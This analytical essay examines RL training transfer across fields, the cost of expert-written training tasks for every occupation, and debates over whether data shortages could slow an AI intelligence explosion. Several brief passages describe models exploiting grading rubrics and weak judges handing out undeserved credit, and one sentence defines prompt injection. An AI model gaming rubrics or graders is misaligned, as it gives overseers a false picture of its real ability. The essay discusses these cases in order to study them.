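Whether a field needs its own expert data seems to depend partly on how much text about it a model has already read. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from each of six fields. The models improved at math, programming and science, which are common in pre-training text, after training in other fields. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and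 answering questions about tables only after training on examples of those tasks. If professions follow the same pattern, those with little written about them would depend most on paid experts.

Transfer was also weaker on harder tests. When the team switched to harder math problems, the smaller model gained about six points on two difficult math tests but fell from 82.3% to 73.1% on an easy programming test. These results suggest that hard tasks, which are mostly what labs pay experts for, can transfer less well than easier ones.

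The same training data can help one model and hurt another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 math problems. Both got better at math, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

They attribute this to RL making a model favor some ways of solving problems over others. Over repeated attempts at a question, Qwen used an average of 3.2 different approaches before training and 2.7 afterward. The model improves in another field if the approaches that math training rewards also work there, and gets worse if they crowd out the ones that field needs. The effect also depends on which approaches the model favored before training, so a lab can't know in advance how a set of tasks will affect other fields.

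### Experiments with office work

Transfer looks stronger when the training tasks resemble whole pieces of work. After training on customer support, GLM 4.6 scored higher on outside tests, gaining 7.4 points on customer service at a different simulated retailer and 6.8 points on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks across 32 applications, from managing servers to grading homework.

A later experiment at Surge tested transfer between less similar kinds of work. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real code repositories, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The model also ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from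 38%, and its fixes added about a quarter as many lines of code as before.

The net gain was about 42 tasks out of 731. The trained model solved 77 tasks that it had failed before, so it must also have failed about 35 that it used to solve.

The office tasks may not account for all of the gain. Before RL, the model learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts at these tasks by a different model, Kimi K2.6. It may have picked up working habits from Kimi that would have helped with any task, in which case some of the gain came from distillation. Ritchie and colleagues also trained only one model, once, and didn't compare the result with training on the same amount of software work, which would probably have helped the model more.

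Surge has a commercial interest in showing that its tasks are useful beyond one job, but others have found gains of similar size. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes how to train an open model, reports that training on about 2,000 general tool-use tasks in simulated databases raised scores on two outside tests by 7.8 and 9.8 points.

The best direct evidence of transfer between professions comes from medicine. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a method that generates rubrics and repairs them when a model exploits them. A model trained this way on medical tasks gained 5.6 points in law, 7.4 in finance, 11.0 in consulting and 13.2 in chemistry. Training with the unrepaired rubrics helped much less. But the tests in these other fields also score answers against rubrics, so the model may partly have learned to write thorough answers that do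 well under any rubric.

| Training tasks | Change on new tasks of the same kind | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 math problems, 1.5-billion-parameter model | +3.1 | −1.8 on average |
| The same, 3-billion-parameter Llama | +6.5 | +1.4 on average |
| 1,000 customer support tasks | +11.4 | +2.0 to +7.4 |
| 363 office tasks | +17.5 | +3.5 to +9.6 |

(All changes are in percentage points. The tests differ in difficulty, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.)

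The pattern fits an environment founder's comment to Barber and Denain that math tasks are easy to create but don't carry over as well to other abilities. A math problem gives a model little practice in tracking a dozen files or checking that a change worked, and most office jobs require both.

Mehta and colleagues credit the transfer partly to realism, but they didn't test a less realistic version. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, compared four environments at Meta and found that realism wasn't the main factor. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped a model more in a simulated science laboratory than training in a simulated household did, even though the household tasks were much more like the laboratory ones. Transfer was better from environments that gave the model a lot of information to sort through and required long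 plans. Adding irrelevant details to what the model saw also improved transfer. Four environments are too few to settle this, but if the result holds, a lab could use cheap environments to teach general working habits and save its experts for what is specific to each field.

### How uneven coverage is

No lab publishes a list of the occupations in its training data. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* addresses a related question by roughly mapping which occupations have public benchmarks. It uses a US Department of Labor database that divides the economy into 923 occupations and 18,797 work tasks. Mercor had a model match the prompts in 29 benchmarks to these tasks and counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it.

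By this measure, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or 5%. They cover at least one task in 208 occupations, or 23%. These include 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics and 5 of 7 in law, but only 9 of 62 in education and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Even within law, the benchmarks test much of lawyers' work but hardly any of the work of legal secretaries or court clerks.

The map counts public tests, not training data, so an occupation without a benchmark may have plenty of private training tasks. Mercor also left out tests that models have nearly mastered and tests that only ask for answers or advice. The second rule would exclude HealthBench, which may help explain the low figure for healthcare. Mercor sells expert data, so it benefits if labs see large gaps to fill. The unevenness is probably real, but 5% is likely too low.

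### What it would cost to cover every occupation

The same list of work tasks gives a rough estimate of what training data for the whole economy would cost. Suppose a lab wants 500 training tasks for each of the 18,797 work tasks, with no transfer between them. It would need about 9.4 million training tasks, which would cost $9.4 billion at $1,000 each. Barber and Denain reported prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, which would put the total between $1.9 billion and $18.8 billion.

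The lab would also need about 47,000 environments, at 200 tasks in each, which would add $940 million if each cost as little as a simple website copy. Many occupations use the same spreadsheet and email programs, though, so the lab could reuse many environments.

The figure of 500 training tasks per work task is an assumption. An average occupation has about 20 work tasks, so it would get about 10,000 training tasks, ten times as many as GLM 4.6 had for customer support. That may still be too few for some jobs. A single work task listed for lawyers covers drafting wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts. On the other hand, many of the 18,797 work tasks are physical, and a language model can't do them without a robot.

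If each training task takes about six hours of expert time, the whole set would take about 56 million hours. Mercor's contractors would need a little over four years at their current pace.

These numbers are large but not impossible. The middle estimate is about half the $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2026. It comes to roughly $10 million per occupation. Workers in each of the smallest occupations on Mercor's wage chart earn about $500 million a year in total, so even for those occupations the data would cost only 2% of one year's pay. Patel makes a similar argument about inefficient training in general, that a lab can afford to teach a model common tasks very wastefully because it can spread the cost over billions of uses.

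Transfer would lower the bill, but replacing worn-out tasks would raise it. The replacements would have to be harder, and they can take experts several times as long to write, as the linguist's rubrics did. The table shows the middle estimate for different amounts of transfer and for either one set of tasks or three successive sets.

| | No transfer | Transfer replaces half the tasks | Transfer replaces 90% |
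|---|---|---|---|
| One set | $9.4 billion | $4.7 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Three sets at the same price | $28 billion | $14 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Three sets, each three times as expensive as the last | $122 billion | $61 billion | $12 billion |

Rising prices make the biggest difference. In the bottom row, the third set accounts for about 70% of the total. A lab would be unlikely to pay that much in every occupation, and would probably stop at the first set wherever the extra skill wasn't worth the money.

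The experiments don't show which column is right. After training on office tasks, the model gained a third as much on software engineering as on new office tasks. If transfer replaced a third of the training tasks, one set would cost $6.3 billion. But a gain in test scores isn't the same as a reduction in the tasks needed, and the gain may not repeat. Once a model has learned to check its results from office work, learning to do so again from accounting or nursing adds little. Later sets would then mostly teach skills specific to each profession, so transfer would save less on them than on the first set.

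## What happens when models surpass the experts?

As models improve, each task that still challenges them takes experts longer to write, and eventually most experts can't write one at all, so useful experts become rarer. But better models can also make more of their own training material, and people can often check work they couldn't have done themselves. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how people in a field determine whether an answer is right.

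### How quickly the pool could shrink

In some fields the pool of experts is already small. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several leading AI companies. Some of the environments train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Red teamers, people who attack systems to find their weaknesses, have to supply the tasks, and McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire," according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. As a seller of environments, he benefits if buyers think expertise is scarce. But the linguist whose output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one also had trouble finding requests that the model failed.

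A simple calculation suggests that the shortage could arrive suddenly. Suppose skill among a million lawyers follows a bell curve, and only a lawyer better than the model can write a task it fails.

| Skill of the model | Lawyers who are still better |
|---|---|
| Average lawyer | 500,000 |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 159,000 |
| 2 standard deviations | 23,000 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1,350 |
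| 4 standard deviations | 32 |

The first step up removes about two thirds of the remaining lawyers, and the last removes 98%. So vendors could have far more expert applicants than work for years, as they do today, and then run short within one or two generations of models.

Experts can still provide useful data after a model surpasses them in most areas. Models' abilities are uneven, and a lawyer who knows how one county court handles its filings may stump a model that is better than she is at nearly everything else. She may also be able to write a problem that she couldn't solve.

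### Problems that people can check but not solve

An engineer who doesn't know how to make a program run twice as fast can still write a test that times it. If the model makes 64 attempts and one passes, RL makes that kind of attempt more likely. That attempt may be better than any demonstration the engineer could have written. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining the winner.

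Mathematics is the clearest recent case. In mid-2025 the best models matched the world's top high school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) says that by December 2026 AI was "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems."

The largest single batch of results came on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. They solve 63% of the problems completely and special cases of another 27%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of compute. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each complete solution. At $165 an hour, $17,000 buys about 100 hours of an expert's time, which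 is very little for a problem that specialists had failed to solve. (One of the most important results came from a separate procedure and probably cost much more.)

That result was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of it as "complete science fiction." Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the full hypothesis.

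The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Lean's own checker and four independently written ones accepted it. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that three days after the release nobody could explain the whole argument, including Alpöge, who credits Claude with the decisive idea. Alpöge gave up on publishing a version in ordinary prose after it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that version at two minutes a page would take about four years of full-time work.

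People can now establish that a result is true without understanding why. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had to read only the definitions behind the final theorem, to check that it stated the hypothesis and not something easier. This checking is still needed as models improve, and a backlog can build up. OpenAI's October release included complete Lean proofs for 42% of its problems, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

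The models still draw heavily on the work of human mathematicians. Roman Sauer recognized one of his own tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. He had published the trick for other mathematicians, not sold it to a lab, and the results can't show how much paid experts contributed to the models' training. They do show that, in a field with reliable checks, models can improve beyond the level of the people who supplied the training material.

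### When experts can't tell which answer is better

No software can verify a negotiating strategy or a treatment plan the way a proof checker verifies a proof. If experts grade the model's answers, the training signal weakens as those answers approach the limit of what experts can judge.

Suppose an expert shown two answers picks the better one with probability q, and a lab asks several experts and goes with the majority. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, the lab needs roughly

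number of judgments = 2.7 × q(1 − q) / (q − 0.5)²

If an expert picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, about 15 judgments are enough to identify it. At 55%, the lab needs about 270 judgments, and at 51% it needs about 6,800. If ten minutes of an expert's time costs $27.50 and each judgment takes that long, the cost of comparing one pair of answers rises from about $400 to $7,400 and then to $186,000. These figures assume that the experts' mistakes are independent. If the experts all tend to favor confident prose and pick the worse answer more than half the time, consulting more of them makes the result less accurate.

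Experts can do better with help, for instance if another model points out a possible error for them to check. Events also eventually settle some questions, as when a court rules on an argument or a patient recovers. But a lawsuit can take years, and a test of whether a drug slows aging could take 60 years, according to Transformer's article.

Even fields with automatic checks depend partly on judgment. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a coding test. He doubts that AI researchers shut away in a data center could tell whether their next model was better at anything outside it or only scored higher on their own tests.

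### Forethought's account of data beyond the human level

Forethought's essay of September 2026 on data bottlenecks takes the opposite view. Tom Davidson, who wrote it, asks whether a lack of data could prevent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software so effectively that progress accelerates without any increase in chips. Forethought divides the need for data into three kinds:

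- Quantity is more of what a lab already has, such as more coding tasks of the same difficulty.
- Quality is better examples of the same skills, such as harder coding tasks or an expert's solution to a difficult math problem.
- Coverage is data on skills that are missing. A lab might have finished financial models in Excel but no record of how anyone built them.

The essay also divides future progress into three phases. In the first, AI becomes able to automate AI research. The second, a software intelligence explosion, starts roughly when a company's AIs, working alone, would make as much research progress as its human researchers working alone. In the third, AI learns thousands of other jobs and spreads through the economy.

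Forethought's largest concession is that, in the first phase, a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. If skills learned through RL don't transfer well, labs may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for nearly every part of the researchers' work. That would be a big job for paid experts, though many of them already work at the labs.

Two months later, evidence from Anthropic made a long delay look less likely. The evaluation group METR reported that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI was the main reason. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought. METR also saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the following 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic had redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

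Forethought doesn't expect data quantity to be a problem in the second phase, because better software gets the same capability from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse data across experiments. Quality is harder. Forethought describes a "human-quality ceiling," roughly the best data that a lab can easily get from experts or from things people have made. A lab moves its data toward this ceiling when it filters out poor web pages or replaces crowdworkers with bankers. To go above it, AI has to create better data than any that exists.

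One way to do this is to let a model think about a problem for a long time and then train it to reach the same answer quickly. At $15 per million tokens, an answer that takes 200,000 tokens of thought costs $3. A million such answers would cost $3 million, compared with $165 million for a million hour-long expert demonstrations. But the extra thought helps only if the longer answer is better and the lab can tell that it is.

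Forethought admits that the ceiling is a vague idea. Experts can already write environments with problems they can't solve but whose solutions they can check. These environments produce data above the ceiling, so paid experts can help models pass it as well as reach it. Forethought also notes that data in many areas has been getting closer to the ceiling for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect of reaching it may be small.

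The coverage problem comes from new techniques. Today's models learned about the transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, from millions of human-written blog posts, tutorials and programs. If AI invents a replacement, there will be no such material. Adding a description of the new technique to the next model's training data won't help much as long as models need many varied examples to learn something well. AI might therefore match human researchers on methods that people developed but do worse than they do on techniques it invented itself. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax." AI can overcome it by generating millions of examples of the new technique in use, or by finding a way to learn from fewer, but either one takes time.

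### Can progress accelerate without human data?

Forethought's main argument is that these problems slow every step of progress by a similar proportion. Suppose that without them AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer, the times become 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second step is still four times as fast as the first.

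A longer series shows how much depends on the word "similar." Without a handicap, the first step in the table below would take eight months, and each later step half as long as the one before. A handicap of 1.5 means a step takes 1.5 times as long.

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| Always 1.5 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 23 |
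| Starts at 1.5 and grows by half each step | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 37 |
| Starts at 1.5 and doubles each step | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Starts at 1.5 and grows 2.5-fold each step | 12 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 29 | 98 |
| Three extra months on every step | 11 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 30.5 |

The constant handicap behaves as Forethought says. A growing handicap can still leave room for acceleration, as long as

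(time of each step ÷ time of the one before, without a handicap) × (growth of the handicap per step) < 1

In Forethought's example, each step would take a quarter as long as the one before without the handicap, so the handicap would have to grow more than fourfold per step to stop the acceleration. If each step would instead take 90% as long, growth of 12% per step would be enough. The argument is therefore robust only if progress would otherwise accelerate sharply.

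Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a judgment, not a calculation. In the table, the constant handicap is well within this limit. The handicap that grows by half each step exceeds it, making the five steps take 2.4 times as long, even though each step is faster than the last.

Passing the ceiling partway through would also cause a temporary slowdown. Suppose three steps would have taken 8, 7 and 6.1 months, and the 50% handicap begins with the second. They now take 8, 10.5 and 9.2 months, so progress slows before it speeds up again. Passing the ceiling could instead make progress accelerate more than the past trend suggests. This would happen if improving data gets gradually harder as it approaches the ceiling, because the growing difficulty would already have slowed recent progress each year, and it would stop growing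 past the ceiling. Forethought thinks this is less likely, because collecting data is so different from creating it from scratch.

### Where the argument could fail

One reason the handicap might grow is that human material would go out of date gradually. Most of what people have written about AI would still apply after one new technique, but perhaps very little would after five. The handicap would then grow over the first several steps and level off once no human material still applied, which could delay acceleration without preventing it.

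Errors in grading are more worrying because they may not level off. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a weak judge, a growing share of the judge's new credit was undeserved, but with a stronger judge the share stayed low. If models improve at judging as fast as they improve at producing, the judge's disadvantage may stay roughly constant. If judging falls behind, each generation of models learns from worse grades than the last. AI research is partly protected because many experiments end in a measurement, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

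The last row of the table shows another problem. Forethought assumes that a handicap multiplies the time each step takes, but some delays don't shrink when the rest of the work gets faster. If every step needs three months of new data from the outside world, no step can take less than three months, however clever the AI researchers are. For the second phase, Forethought answers that AI companies wouldn't need the outside world, because they want to improve AI research, which they can watch being done in their own offices.

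A reader raised a different objection in a comment on the essay in Forethought's newsletter. Good research judgment has to keep up with a changing field, the reader argued, so acceleration may be impossible until AI learns from new experience about as efficiently as people do. Forethought partly answers this in its footnotes. People would keep doing the parts of research for which little data exists, and without them, AI could get by with constant testing and very long thinking. No human has ten years' experience with a brand-new technique either, while thousands of copies of a model can practice it at once. But that advantage comes only after AI has become good at learning from its own practice, which the reader thinks has to happen first.

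The assumption that progress would otherwise accelerate is in doubt. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that AI's ability to improve itself would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to keep progress going. If he is right, each step takes longer than the last with or without human data. Davidson takes the doubling of speed at Anthropic as evidence for acceleration but writes that it "could still go either way." He thinks a shortage of compute could plausibly be an obstacle, partly because some techniques can be shown to work only in very large training runs. In Forethought's podcast episode that month, *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), he still held that a shortage of data wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion.

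### Data for every other job

AI would need the most knowledge from people outside the labs in the third phase. Forethought expects AI to learn at least as efficiently as humans by then, because learning methods transfer to new tasks much better than trained models do. A network trained to play chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning method. Labs could develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and try it on a few real jobs.

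AI would still need to observe people doing each job. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras, which would yield about 300 years of experience in four months. The exact figure is 333 years, or about 690,000 hours per job at 40 hours a week. For the 923 occupations on Mercor's list, the total is around 640 million hours, more than ten times the 56 million that experts would need to write training tasks for all of them. But the workers would be doing their ordinary jobs, so a lab would only have to pay them something on top of their wages. At an extra $10 an hour, the recordings would cost $6.4 billion, less than the $9.4 billion that 9.4 million training tasks would cost at $1,000 each.

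Three hundred years of experience collected from 1,000 people isn't the same as 300 continuous years of one career. A four-month recording of an architect won't show whether a roof they designed leaks five years later. Forethought also accepts that when only one person does a job, AI would have to follow that person like an apprentice.

Reed expects the process to be slower. Even if everyone at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he told Transformer, a lab would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use such data would take longer still. He thinks such delays would add several years. For many tasks, he adds in his own essay, the useful data doesn't exist yet, and a better learning method can't make up for its absence. Books about running a company describe the work, but they don't record each decision and its result, and nobody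 knows how customers will respond to a new product until someone offers it to them.

Companies may also refuse to share their data because their rivals could end up using AI trained on it. Forethought thinks an AI company could offer them more than their businesses are worth, or train a separate model that only the company supplying the data can use. In its example of how such deals could fail, three firms each supply one part of a sandwich and earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm is now indispensable and takes $4 of that. When everyone sells, at least one firm gets no more than $3, so it would do better to hold out for the $4.

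Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, because once one firm uses it, its competitors have to follow quickly. Hospitals, courts and schools face much less of that pressure. Good results are also hard to measure there, so they may be among the last to do without expert judgment.
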